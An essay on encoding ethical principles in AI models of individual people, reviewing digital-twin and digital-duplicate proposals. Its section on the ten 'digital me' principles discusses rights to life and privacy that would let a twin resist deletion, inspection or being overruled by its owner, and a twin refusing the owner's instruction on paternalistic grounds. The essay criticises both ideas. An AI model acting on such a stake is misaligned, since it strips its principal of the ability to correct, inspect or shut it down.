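# Building ethical principles into AI models of individual people

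## Models of a person, and what makes an ethical principle explicit

A personal model is an AI system built to reproduce or represent the judgments or conduct of one particular person, called the represented person. The idea goes by several names. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a "mimetic model" as an algorithm trained on one individual's data in a domain such as chess or e-mail to simulate what that individual would do in new situations there. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader term, "cognitive digital twin", for a regularly updated representation of a specific person's thinking that is used to predict or simulate that person or to act as their proxy.

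A film recommender guesses at its user's taste, and a travel assistant may learn that its owner hates early flights, but this personalisation does not make either one a personal model, because neither stands in for the user. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) separates personalised agents, which are tools customised for a user, from personal agents, which replicate the user. The line can be hard to draw in practice. Bonagiri and colleagues draw it by the model's function rather than the vendor's label, so even a model of "patients like Diego" becomes a concern once a clinic treats its output as evidence of what Diego himself thinks.

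### What such models are for

Wellyanto and colleagues built a model to imitate their lead author. They gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro (now long out of date), access to 434,085 messages from his chats, along with his personality scores, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. His friends and colleagues then chatted by text with two hidden participants and had to pick which one was him. When the system played against a friend impersonating him, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it played against him, they picked him in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs significantly from chance.

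Other uses require more of a model than a convincing manner. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* describes *iSAGE*, a hypothetical adviser built by adapting a language model to texts that bear on a person's ethical views. The person could consult it before making a decision. An adviser does not have to model a particular person, however. *Rage against the authority machines* describes a "Socratic" adviser that starts from no predefined values and helps users find the gaps and biases in their own reasoning.

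A model can also act for the person. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine Maya, a designer and team lead whose twin drafts her replies, negotiates her schedule and attends low-priority meetings in her place. *From Role to Person* (2026) would forbid much of this. It proposes "twin agents" that stand in for an absent colleague but must never impersonate the colleague or commit actions on their behalf. A voting model only ranks a set of options as the person would, and a program counts the ranking as that person's vote. WeBuildAI, a system for distributing donated food, works this way.

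The last use is deciding for someone who no longer can. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model that would predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Nobody has yet put one into clinical use. Its standard would be substituted judgment, under which a proxy decides as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits that standard into a counterfactual question (what would this patient have chosen?) and a normative claim (that choice is the right one to follow). A predictor can at best answer the question, so people must supply the normative claim, which is an ethical principle.

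### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguished four senses in which a machine can be an ethical agent. The part of Maya's twin that answers her messages can illustrate all four.

A model of a person is an *ethical-impact agent* simply because its replies do good or harm. If it gives a client the wrong delivery date, the client plans around that date and loses money. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (Kocarev and Koteska, 2020) proposes a learning agent that represents an individual, and it places even the raw data about a person on this level.

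A system is an *implicit ethical agent* if its programmers build a safeguard into its design, such as a filter that stops any message containing bank details. The filter works without any representation of why leaking bank details is wrong. Cash machines are also implicit ethical agents, since they check the account and limit the daily withdrawal.

An *explicit ethical agent* has general principles and applies them to particular cases. Moor describes such agents as acting from ethics, not merely according to it. Suppose a client asks Maya's twin why a design is late, and the reason is a colleague's illness. A twin with principles about honesty and confidentiality would have to find a reply that respects both, perhaps by saying that the team is short-staffed. Kocarev and Koteska expect the more advanced versions of their "digital me" to be explicit ethical agents, and suggest two sets of principles,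 one based on consequences and the other on duties.

A *full ethical agent*, such as Maya, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor left open whether a machine could ever be one, and thought work on machine ethics could continue without settling that question.

The boundary between implicit and explicit ethical agents matters most for personal models and is also the least settled. In an earlier version of the essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor conceded that the difference may sometimes be "only a matter of degree". *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) draws a stricter line. It argues that a machine that picks the action with the highest total from a table of utilities is only implicitly ethical, even if it infers the utilities itself, as long as it does so without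 autonomy. It also objects to sorting machines by their internal logic, because modern systems are too opaque to inspect, and proposes a test based on behaviour instead. To pass, an agent must behave in a way that some theory of what counts as ethical predicts better than any rival theory does, and it must be impossible to guarantee that the agent will always comply.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues had legal liability in mind, and their test suits that purpose. It suits Maya less well, because she wants to know which rule her twin follows when it writes to her clients, and an outside observer's theory of its behaviour gives her nothing to edit. She needs to classify the principle rather than the agent. An explicit principle is an ethical rule or weighting that someone has stated somewhere in the system, that the system uses in its decisions, and that people can inspect. A code of conduct on the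 vendor's website is not explicit in this sense if the software never consults it. Nor is a habit of flattering important clients that the twin has picked up from old e-mails, since it affects the replies but nobody has written it down. A numerical weight for honesty is explicit, although Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would still call the machine that uses it implicit.

### Principles, values and preferences

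*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) defines a value as a state of affairs that people believe is good and so must take into account when they decide. People use values to rank options. In one of the paper's examples, someone who values honesty and cannot afford a book ranks both paying for it and leaving without it above stealing it. Different values often lead to different rankings of the same options. In another example, a politician who cares about both a forest and local jobs approves a chemical plant only with a high-quality filter and a promise to replant trees.

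A principle turns a value into guidance about what to do. For example, "do not promise a date that you have not checked" and the more demanding "correct a client's false impression even when nobody asks" both serve honesty. Two people can both value honesty but disagree about which principle to follow. A preference is one person's ranking of particular options, and it may have no moral content. Maya may prefer short replies simply because she types slowly.

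A choice can show a preference directly, but attributing a value to someone means interpreting many of their choices. If Maya always sends the softer of two drafts, she may value kindness, or she may want to avoid an argument with her manager.

### Four encodings

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) sorts the methods for giving a system ethical principles into top-down ones, which encode stated rules, bottom-up ones, which learn from people's judgments, and hybrids. For models of individual people, it helps to divide these methods further by the form the principle finally takes.

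**Logical rules.** A programmer writes a condition and a consequence, such as "if a reply contains a promise and nobody has checked the calendar, hold the reply." *ApplE* (2025), a structured vocabulary of applied ethics for machines, uses if–then rules to label an action's moral nature from facts about the situation. An older medical system, MedEthEx, applied four principles of medical ethics, and according to *Black Box Deployed* (2025), an auditor can trace its recommendations back through the steps of inference. Anyone who can read the notation can inspect a rule, and changing a rule changes every later decision that depends on it. The weak point is that some other component has to recognise that "see you Friday with the drawings" is a promise. Rigid rules also cope badly with cases that their programmers did not foresee.

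**Numerical weights learned from choices.** Here the designers describe each option by a few features and ask the person to choose between pairs of options, a method called pairwise comparison. A program then looks for the weights that best reproduce the answers. In a common version each option gets a score U, the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and the probability that the person picks A over B is

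P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(A) − U(B)))).

Suppose Maya's answers yield a weight of 2 for candour and 1 for courtesy. A blunt reply with one unit of candour and no courtesy scores 2, a soft reply with one unit of courtesy and no candour scores 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that she sends the blunt one. If she cuts the weight on candour to 0.5, that chance falls to about 38%. She can therefore read the weights, change them and work out the effect. But the model contains neither her reasons nor any consideration that the designers left off the list of features. Learning from people can also produce explicit rules. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review of the field, cites GenEth, which used input from ethics experts to learn such rules for choices in medical cases.

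**Written instructions to a language model.** The principle is a sentence in ordinary language, which the model receives along with the conversation. Swoboda and Lauwaert call this approach "ethical prompting" and count it, with a design they call an "artificial conscience", among the methods that made artificial agents behave more ethically in text-based games. It is the easiest encoding to read and edit, and Maya could do both herself. But she could not tell from the text how much it affects a given reply. *Black Box Deployed* argues that language models do not follow rules robustly and only approximate patterns of behaviour. Her instructions would also rank below the rules of the company that made the model, and they would share the prompt with other text. In the system that Wellyanto and colleagues built, the autobiography, which included the author's ethical beliefs, took up about 3,300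 tokens (word fragments) of each prompt, alongside some 25,000 tokens of old messages.

**Training on a person's data.** Fine-tuning adjusts a language model's internal parameters until its output resembles the person's own writing. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique of the patient predictor, describes it as a language model fine-tuned on a patient's digital footprint. People can inspect the training data and the model's replies. They can also add or delete examples and retrain the model, but they have to test the new version to find out what the change did. How well a model matches a person's style is also a poor guide to how well it matches their opinions. Wellyanto and colleagues report on an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which fine-tuning did better on everyday chat, while methods that look up relevant old messages did better on personal opinions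 and preferences.

Training a model on someone's data is therefore not enough to yield an explicit principle. One reason is that the parameters have no labels, so the model contains no line such as "candour: 2". The bigger reason is that many different rules fit the same record. Bonagiri and colleagues give the example of a system that correctly predicts that a patient will miss appointments but attributes this to low motivation, when the cause is unreliable transport. Similarly, a model trained on Maya's soft e-mails could predict the next soft e-mail without showing whether she wrote it out of kindness or caution.

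Asking the trained model what its principles are does not reliably fix this, because its answer is one more piece of generated text and may not describe what shaped its earlier replies. Similarly, if the training data includes Maya's statement "I never promise a date I haven't checked", the model may repeat the sentence without using the principle. Only tests can show whether the model uses it.

We also can't rely on the people around her to notice that the values are wrong. When Wellyanto and colleagues ran their game with only human players, in ten groups of three who knew one another, the players mostly judged by vocabulary, typing habits and traits such as sociability, and rarely mentioned values. The topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, may have given them little chance to.

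### Imposing a principle or copying the person

Suppose a company adds the explicit principle "be polite" to every twin it sells. McIlroy-Young and colleagues discuss a nearly identical case, in which a model answers e-mail more politely than its owner would. Fewer readers take offence, but the replies misrepresent the owner and may deceive the people who receive them. For example, a colleague would have known from a curt reply that Maya was annoyed, but can't tell from the model's polite one.

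A personal model left unaltered copies the person's biases and may amplify them, and it can work at a scale that the person cannot. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine someone prone to offensive comments who sets up models of himself on several dating sites at once. The central difficulty in giving ethical principles to personal models is that a principle imposed on everyone's model to correct such faults can make a model unlike the person it represents.

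How much weight to give common rules and how much to give a person's own principles depends on the use. Strangers bear the harm when a model acts, which is a good reason for some common rules. The case of an incapacitated patient is nearly the opposite, because substituted judgment exists to keep other people's principles from displacing the patient's. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point to power of attorney as an older arrangement of the same kind, in which a proxy is supposed to carry out someone else's intent. Such a proxy must still obey the law, and the Exosoul project similarly lets personal preferences vary within legal limits. Moor cautions designers who are confident of their principles that even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, she could still justifiably want to choose it herself.

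Anyone who says that an imposed principle makes a model "unlike the person" has to specify in what respect. McIlroy-Young and colleagues define fidelity as accuracy in matching the target's behaviour, which covers the person's *choices*. A model could instead be faithful to the person's *stated principles*, the rules they profess, or to their *endorsed values*, the ones they stand by on reflection.

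In Maya's case, the three kinds of fidelity lead to different replies. Bonagiri and colleagues note that her twin may infer her values from e-mails written under hierarchy and time pressure, and that it commits her to deadlines she would have questioned. To extend their example, suppose a client asks for a finished design by Friday. Maya has nearly always said yes to such requests. But when she set up the twin, she wrote that it should refuse any date the team could not comfortably meet, and the team could not comfortably meet this one. If someone talked it through with her, she would say that she cares about her team having a say over its own workload, and that she would rather ask them before answering. A twin faithful to her choices would say yes, one faithful to her stated principle would say no, and one faithful to her endorsed values would say "let me ask the team and write to you tomorrow".

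Each target also needs its own test. For choices, researchers can hold back some of Maya's old e-mails and check whether the twin predicts them, and the twin's yes passes that test. For stated principles, they can compare the twin's replies with the rule she wrote. Endorsed values are harder to test because somebody has to ask Maya, and the twin may have influenced her answer. Bonagiri and colleagues warn of an "epistemic authority shift", in which a person and those around them come to trust the model's account over the person's own. If the client takes the yes as Maya's considered judgment, and Maya gets used to seeing herself described as accommodating, her later answers may drift toward the model. A patient who has lost capacity may be unable to answer, and ethicists disagree about whether past or present values should then count.

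## The "digital me" proposal and its ten principles

Kocarev and Koteska propose ten ethical principles for a "digital me", which a designer of a personal model could use as a starting point. Their paper is philosophical, and they did not build a system or run an experiment. They finished it in December 2020 and published a journal version with the same ten principles in January 2022. In the journal version, they added that Microsoft had since patented a chatbot modelled on a specific person, living or dead, and that they expected real "digital me-s" to exist soon.

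They define a digital me as an autonomous agent that makes decisions, learns and represents an individual. A chess program counts as an agent because it can act, unlike an archive of someone's e-mails. They assume that a digital me contains a model of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which it uses to judge the person it represents, other people and other digital me-s. They also give it algorithms for planning and for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. They cite MuZero, a 2019 program that learned to master chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules, as an example of reinforcement learning.

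The proposal also claims that a digital me would be "practically immortal", meaning that it would last at least twice the average human life, or 145.26 years on the 2020 figure. It bases this claim on three arguments, which are that a personality profile takes up little storage, that laws on deleting data are hard to apply to AI systems, and that quantum information is conserved. The last argument would apply equally to a burned letter, and it gives no reason to think the program would still run.

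### From raw data to the perfect model

Kocarev and Koteska associate each person with an infinite series of models, dm(0), dm(1), dm(2) and so on up to dm(∞). The first is the raw data and the last is the person. Each model covers every property that the earlier ones cover. If P(k) stands for the set of properties in dm(k), then

P(0) ⊆ P(1) ⊆ P(2) ⊆ …

For Maya, the designer in the earlier examples, dm(0) might be her e-mail archive. Later models might add her vocabulary and then her personality scores. Nobody can reach dm(∞), because every model of a person contains some error.

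The series has three problems. By the paper's own definition, dm(0) is not a digital me, because data cannot act. Kocarev and Koteska also expect different companies to build different models of the same person. If one company models Maya's writing style and another models her spending, neither model contains the other, so they cannot both belong to the series. Finally, a higher number does not guarantee greater fidelity, because a model that adds a bad guess about Maya's politics covers more of her but may match her less well.

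Kocarev and Koteska class the early models in the series as, at most, implicit ethical agents in Moor's terms. They expect more advanced models to have ethical principles implemented directly in their programming or reasoning, and add that this may already have happened, though they name no example. They then posit two thresholds. Above k\*, a model represents the person's mind well enough to have some rudimentary consciousness, free will and intentionality. Above k_m, it can learn morality and counts as a full ethical agent. This contradicts their earlier statement that every model short of dm(∞) lacks the conditions for full ethical agency. They also give no way to measure k, so nobody could establish whether a product had passed either threshold.

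### What the ten principles would require

The list has two principles about consequences, five about duties and three about rights. The examples in the right-hand column apply each principle to Maya's twin.

| Principle | What it asks | What it would require of Maya's twin |
|---|---|---|
| **Consequences** | | |
| Benefit of digital me | Take account of the good an action does for the digital me and its person | Estimate what Maya, and the twin itself, would gain from a meeting before accepting it |
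| Benefit of digital me-s | Take account of the good it does for other people and other digital me-s | Count the morning a client would lose as well as the one Maya would save |
| **Duties** | | |
| Benevolence | Help those in need, in the digital and physical worlds | Help a new colleague who cannot open a file, even if Maya gains nothing |
| Paternalism | Help others pursue their best interests when they cannot do so themselves | Ask for an extension while Maya is unconscious in hospital |
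| Harm | Do not harm people or digital me-s | Hold back a sarcastic reply that would humiliate a junior designer |
| Honesty | Do not deceive people or digital me-s | Never invent an excuse for a late design |
| Lawfulness | Do not break the law | Refuse to send a client's personal data to someone with no right to it |
| **Rights** | | |
| Autonomy | Respect a digital me's freedom to act | Let a colleague's twin make its own decisions |
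| Justice | Respect a digital me's right to due process, compensation for harm and a fair share of benefits | Hear another twin's account before blaming it for a double booking |
| Rights | Respect a digital me's rights to life, information, privacy, free expression and safety | Refuse an order to spy on a colleague's twin or delete it |

Benevolence is harder to limit for a machine than for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* devotes a section to the worry that a duty to benefit others may demand too much. In practice, people help only until they run out of time and energy. Maya's twin does not get tired, so it could offer help to everyone who has ever written to her, and Maya would have to keep those promises.

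The rights group is odd in a different way, because it covers how Maya should treat her own twin as well as how that twin should treat other twins. She would have to leave it free to act, hear it out before correcting it and keep it running. The principles on harm and honesty protect Maya as they protect everyone else, but nothing on the list entitles her to overrule her own model, read its records or switch it off. This suits Kocarev and Koteska's aim of defining the digital me as a separate ethical entity with its own rights and duties, but it is a poor fit for a proxy that is supposed to carry out someone else's wishes.

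### Where the list comes from

The missing rights appear in the original list, in Fieser's (2014) *An Entry on Applied Ethics*, an excerpt from his encyclopedia article "Ethics". Fieser gives ten principles in the same order, with the same three groupings and nearly the same wording. The article first appeared in 2003 and he last updated it in 2009, so his list predates Kocarev and Koteska's. They cite the article for its definition of metaethics, the study of the origin and meaning of ethical concepts, but do not credit it for the list.

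Most of Kocarev and Koteska's changes add digital me-s to the people whom a principle already covers, but in the last three principles they replace the person with a digital me. Fieser asks for respect for "a person's freedom over his/her actions or physical body", while they ask for respect for the freedom of a digital me. They make the same substitution in the principles of justice and rights.

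Fieser also had another use in mind, which was to help people debate issues such as abortion and gun control. He explains that there are perhaps hundreds of rival moral principles and that many give opposite answers, so debaters usually consult several representative ones and see where the weight of the evidence lies. He left out duties to God because he wanted principles that both sides would respect, and such duties would not persuade a nonbeliever.

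Kocarev and Koteska, by contrast, present the ten principles as "derived from the Golden Rule", the maxim that you should treat others as you would like them to treat you. They do not show the derivation. The claim needs an argument because Fieser took the principles from competing theories on the grounds that no single principle could settle a dispute.

The Golden Rule can justify some of the ten principles. In *Ethical Theory*, a textbook chapter updated in 2024, Fieser reasons that if I would want people to feed me when I was starving, I should help feed the starving. This supports the principle of benevolence, and the same reasoning supports the principles on harm and honesty. But the rule is about how to treat others, so it gives Maya's twin no reason to count her benefit or its own. It supports lawfulness only for laws that the reasoner would want other people to obey, and paternalism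 only if the reasoner would want someone to step in.

Kocarev and Koteska also equate the Golden Rule, for the purposes of their paper, with Kant's categorical imperative, which they word as a ban on imposing on others what you do not wish for yourself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* calls such a ban the "silver rule". The silver rule can support restraint but not a duty to help. Kant himself distinguished his principle from the Golden Rule. He objected that a criminal could turn the Golden Rule against the judge who sentences him, as Philosophy Now's *The Golden Rule Revisited* recounts.

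The best case for the derivation comes from the philosopher Marcus Singer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treated the Golden Rule as a procedure for generating more specific rules, in which people imagine changing places with those they affect. The ten principles could be rules generated this way. However, the procedure depends on what the reasoner would want, and the encyclopedia article notes that "as you would have them do" might refer to what someone wishes for, prefers, would consent to or thinks they are owed. Someone might wish for lavish generosity but consent to bare fairness, so different readings produce different rules.

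A personal model also raises the question of whose wants to use. If the twin uses Maya's, it will impose her tastes on other people. Philosophy Now gives the example of someone who likes being provoked into arguments and so feels free to provoke others. Similarly, if Maya enjoys blunt criticism, her twin would give it to everyone. *Golden rule reasoning, moral judgment, and law* avoids this by detaching the rule from both parties' desires and defending it as a principle of fairness. That is a reasonable repair, but the rule would then reflect nothing particular to Maya and would give the same answer for every person's twin.

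Kocarev and Koteska argue that human rules about harming, helping and deceiving exist largely to preserve life, and would mean something different to an agent that cannot die. If the twin treats people as it would itself want to be treated, it therefore has no obvious reason to arrive at a ban on killing. This means their description of a digital me undermines their account of where its principles come from.

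### Three conflicts

Suppose Maya tells white lies. When a junior designer sends her a weak draft, she writes "Lovely start!" and then lists the changes. Her twin has learned this habit from her old e-mails, and now it receives another weak draft. The honesty principle rules out her usual reply, but the harm principle and fidelity to her choices both favour it.

The twin could write "This doesn't work yet" instead. But the junior designer knows how Maya normally writes, and if he thinks the message is hers, he may conclude that she has lost faith in him. The reply would then mislead him about Maya even though it is true of the draft, so the honesty principle also counts against it. The twin could tell him that it wrote the message itself and that it never tells white lies. That would clear up the confusion, but the twin would no longer sound like Maya.

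The effect of the honesty principle also depends on whether Maya would endorse her white lies on reflection, which can't be determined from her e-mails. If she would be embarrassed by them, the principle brings the twin closer to her endorsed values. But if she would defend them as ordinary kindness to beginners, a twin that obeys the principle departs from her endorsed values as well as her choices.

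Paternalism and autonomy conflict when Maya, exhausted, tells the twin to accept a fourth project. The paternalism principle applies only when people cannot pursue their best interests themselves. It clearly covers Maya when she is unconscious, but it is debatable whether it covers her when she is tired and stubborn, and Kocarev and Koteska offer no test. In Fieser's version, her freedom over her own actions would weigh against any interference. *Ethical Theory* also quotes John Stuart Mill, who held that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel them. In the digital-me version, the freedom belongs to the twin. If the twin turns the project down, paternalism might justify the refusal and autonomy would protect it, but no principle specifically supports Maya's instruction.

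Maya's interests can also conflict with her twin's. If she changes jobs and wants to delete the twin, its right to life counts against deletion. The first principle includes benefits to both the digital me and its person, but gives no rule for weighing them against each other. If she only wants to read the twin's records, its right to privacy counts against that, even though many of the records are her own messages. Copying makes the conflict worse. Kocarev and Koteska warn about the endless copying of digital me-s, yet their second principle counts benefits to other digital me-s. If each copy counts separately, the interests of a thousand copies of Maya's twin could outweigh hers.

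### No weights, order or encoding

The paper doesn't settle these cases, because Kocarev and Koteska neither weight nor rank the principles. The numbering restarts at one in each group, so it can't serve as a ranking. The twin's choice can depend on the weights. Suppose the white lie avoids 2 units of harm and reduces honesty by 1 unit. If both principles have a weight of 1, the lie scores 2 − 1 = 1, and the twin tells it. If honesty has a weight of 3, the lie scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the twin tells the truth. If honesty takes absolute priority, the twin tells the truth however much harm that does.

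Fieser's own example shows that a list of principles can support both sides of a dispute. In 1982 a couple in Bloomington, Indiana, had a severely disabled baby, known as Baby Doe, whose stomach was not connected to its throat. Surgery could have corrected this, but the parents refused it, the local courts supported them, and the baby died after six days. Fieser cites the right to life and paternalism in favour of surgery and the personal and social burdens against it, and reports that the parents and courts gave more weight to the burdens. In *Ethical Theory* he returns to the case with a longer list of principles and favours surgery, in part because the doctor had described life with Down's syndrome too bleakly. He now bases the case for surgery on the baby's rights and dignity, protection against unfairness and the prevention of harm, and no longer on paternalism. The case against surgery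 still rests on the personal and social burdens, but they carry less weight when the child's life is described less bleakly.

The longer list also includes the principle that stronger moral obligations may override weaker ones, which the digital-me list lacks. It comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who described prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a weightier duty in the same situation overrides it. Fieser suggests that this may be the most important principle, and notes that Ross thought no mechanical procedure could determine which duty takes priority. A program needs some procedure where a person could use judgment, and GenEth's method of learning rules from ethicists is one attempt to supply it.

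Kocarev and Koteska do not choose an encoding either. They refer readers to a "Section 4.3.3" for principles that developers could implement, but the paper has no such section, and the list gives only the wording of each principle. Five of the ten begin with "acknowledge", which makes sense as advice to someone weighing both sides of an argument, but a program could acknowledge a benefit to Maya by logging it and then ignore it.

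Written instructions would leave the weighing to the language model's training, and logical rules would need definitions of deception, harm and need precise enough for software to detect them. Kocarev and Koteska recognise this difficulty. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, they consider it harder for a digital me to see that a situation calls for a moral rule than to have the right rule, and they expect only models above k\* to manage it. Until someone encodes them in either way, the ten principles are stated but not explicit in the sense used here, because no system the paper describes uses them to decide anything.

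### A model that learns its own morality

Above the second threshold, k_m, the principles might not stay fixed. Kocarev and Koteska expect digital me-s to learn to be moral the way MuZero learned to play games. They say these models might become more moral than humans, less moral, or moral in a way humans would not recognise. They concede that the represented person cannot guarantee the model's moral judgments.

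Their main argument for divergence is that human ethics largely serves to preserve life and a digital me does not face death, so its ethics may come to differ from ours. Each step is weak. Much of human ethics has little to do with survival, including most of what Maya and her colleagues owe one another. An agent that lasts 146 years can still come to an end, but the paper treats a long life as one in which death is "no longer possible". A twin that learns from Maya's messages is learning from someone mortal, so its own durability would affect its ethics only if something in its training made durability matter.

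The argument also relies on the assumption that a model has rudimentary consciousness once it represents a person's mental properties well enough. Kocarev and Koteska give little support for this, and representing a property is different from having it. A program can predict from Maya's e-mails that she is anxious without being anxious itself. Their example of such a representation is a model of the Big Five traits. They assume that every digital me contains such a model, so if that is enough, every digital me already has rudimentary consciousness.

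Much of the list still holds without this assumption. Kocarev and Koteska describe a rival view, from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, that a moral agent needs only to interact with its surroundings, act independently of them and adapt. On that view, a twin could have duties without being conscious, but a right to life or safety is harder to justify for something that may feel nothing. A designer who doubts that machines are conscious could keep the first seven principles, delete the references to digital me-s as beneficiaries, and apply the last three to people instead, as Fieser did.

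There are more ordinary reasons to expect a model that learns to drift away from its person. Kocarev and Koteska point out that people change over time and that a model evolving separately will diverge from them. The comparison with MuZero suggests another reason. MuZero learns from winning and losing games, but moral decisions have no such built-in result, so whoever builds the twin has to decide what to reward. If the reward is Maya's approval of each reply, the twin will move toward what she approves of when she reads it, and if the reward is her clients' satisfaction, it will learn to say yes to Friday.

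## Conditions for permissible digital duplicates, and which can become rules of the model

Kocarev and Koteska's ten principles cover how a personal model should behave, but they give Maya no say in whether anyone makes one of her. In 2024, the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm took up that question for "digital duplicates", which they define as partial, at least semi-autonomous digital recreations of real people. The term covers personal models and copies of a face or voice, such as the AI versions of Abba.

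The "minimally viable permissibility principle" allows creating and using a digital duplicate of a person when five conditions hold: the person gives informed consent, the duplicate has at least minimal positive value, outsiders know they are dealing with a duplicate, someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks, and the context does not call for the real person.

Danaher and Nyholm wanted a principle that people with very different moral theories could accept. They had in mind opponents such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called for a ban on all "counterfeit people" but let researchers build a duplicate of him. If some duplicates meet conditions that nearly everyone accepts, a total ban is harder to defend.

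A duplicate that meets all five conditions is permissible, though not necessarily a good idea. Danaher and Nyholm do not claim that each condition is necessary. Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, treat all five as minimum requirements and conclude that people should avoid duplication wherever one fails. That does not follow, because under the principle a duplicate that fails a condition may still be permissible, such as a research duplicate of a recently dead politician.

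### The reasons and the doubts

Consent protects Maya's control over her own identity. She must know who is copying her and why, and be able to try the duplicate before anyone else uses it. She can veto it then or withdraw consent later, and a new use requires fresh consent. Danaher and Nyholm think this is workable because medicine already has procedures for informed consent. They worry that people will agree to duplicates as they do to software licenses, without reading the terms. They also expect disputes about what counts as a new use.

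Requiring consent is harder to justify for a duplicate that nobody else will see. If people may throw darts at a picture of their boss, it seems they may also build a private duplicate of the boss to shout at. Danaher and Nyholm reply that the duplicate may not stay private and that it requires much more personal data than a picture. Neither reply works well against a duplicate that runs offline and uses only the boss's published writing. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* proposes a right based on the person's autonomy and authority, so the boss would not have to show later harm. But people also rehearse arguments with their boss in their heads, and a defender of the right has to explain why doing this with software is different.

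Some people can no longer renew their consent. Danaher and Nyholm want duplicates of the dead to require consent given during life or, failing that, a waiting period, perhaps of about 70 years, as with copyright. This matters for the duplicates that Kozlovski and Makhortykh discuss in connection with Holocaust testimony in *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems*, because a survivor who has died cannot approve a new use. For living people whose cognition is failing, *Non-death loss and GenAI* recommends reassessing consent periodically and restricting any duplicate that neither the person nor a valid surrogate has approved.

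The condition of positive value is easy to meet. A duplicate that Maya keeps for her own amusement would pass. But other people must be able to recognise the value, so a fraudster's income from a duplicate does not count as positive value.

Transparency matters because people transfer their trust in a particular person to that person's duplicate. A patient who hears a cancer diagnosis from what seems to be her own doctor will probably take it more seriously than if she knew it came from a duplicate. Danaher and Nyholm favour reminding people often that they are interacting with a duplicate, even at the risk of overdoing it. They would also require the represented person to understand this, so someone with dementia who might mistake the duplicate for herself should not use one.

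They suspect that harm mitigation is the hardest condition to satisfy, because a digital duplicate is easy to copy and hard to destroy, like the music files that the industry could not stop people from sharing. They leave open whether better security or a "kill" switch would reduce the risk enough. By default, they would make the party with the most control responsible for mitigation, but sometimes whoever benefits most or can best afford it. Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2024), describes the risks as significant and hard to mitigate, and on the podcast Pondering AI he declined to duplicate himself.

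These doubts weaken the argument against a ban. The principle requires "appropriate" mitigation, so someone who thinks no mitigation is good enough could accept the principle and still want to outlaw duplicates.

The last condition is that duplicates not be used where it matters that the real person is present. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of someone too busy to talk to their spouse in the evening who sends a duplicate to do it. The duplicate is a poor substitute because it matters to the spouse who is listening. This condition is the easiest to meet, because people only have to refrain from using duplicates in some situations. But they will disagree about which situations. For example, a student may want the real teacher when the teacher thinks a duplicate will do.

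Fenwick and Jurcys report two further criticisms. Miyahara and Shimizu argue that the principle overlooks the loss of value when rare talents become easy to clone, and Singh and colleagues warn that relying on such technology may erode practical wisdom. Both harms could affect people who never consented, such as the designers who compete with Maya's duplicate. Fenwick and Jurcys themselves object that the conditions can't be enforced. They want individuals to have legal "dominion" over their data, including the right to exclude others and to profit from its use. Jurcys co-founded a personal-data company, so he has a commercial interest in this proposal.

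### The Singapore meeting

In September 2025 an international group of experts met for two days in Singapore to discuss the ethics of duplicates. The meeting led to a preprint, *Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025), and a journal version in July 2026, *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*.

The journal version's 23 authors include Nyholm, Jurcys, Kozlovski, one of the builders of the Dennett duplicate, and four of the researchers who proposed the personalised patient preference predictor. Because so many of them had built or proposed duplicates, their agreement is weak evidence that opponents would agree.

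Hurshman and colleagues argue that people should treat duplicates as tools for specific contexts, not as a general-purpose technology. Their two-tier framework rests on harm and proportionality, supported by four values: permission to use information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. Most of this overlaps with the five conditions, but access is new. They aim to reduce the harm duplicates do, which assumes that some will be in use.

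The group did not assign fixed weights to the values. Their importance can vary between medicine, education, memorials and entertainment, so two people could accept the framework and still disagree about a particular griefbot, a chatbot that imitates someone who has died. The title also became more cautious, changing from "an International Ethical Consensus" in the preprint to "towards" one in the journal version. *Multi-stakeholder perspectives on governing innovation in the digital afterlife* similarly found, in interviews with 69 stakeholders about re-creations of the dead, that most thought some governance was necessary but there was little consensus on which kind.

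The preference for narrow tools is the most useful part of the agreement for a designer. A duplicate that only teaches chemistry has a fairly clear boundary that a rule can refer to, whereas one meant to do everything Maya does has no such boundary.

### Dividing the work between makers and model

Each condition places duties on the people who make or use a duplicate, and some conditions can also become explicit principles in the model. The table lists the duties and principles for Maya's twin.

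| Condition | What people have to do | What a rule in the twin could do |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Inform Maya, let her try the twin and record what she permits | Refuse tasks outside the recorded permissions |
| Positive value | Decide whether the twin is worth making | Refuse plainly malicious tasks |
| Transparency | Tell clients that Maya uses a twin | Identify itself as a model in each conversation and message |
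| Harm mitigation | Secure the files, keep a way to shut the twin down and compensate people it harms | Decline to promise, sign or buy anything in her name |
| Context | Decide which occasions require Maya herself | Pass those occasions to her |

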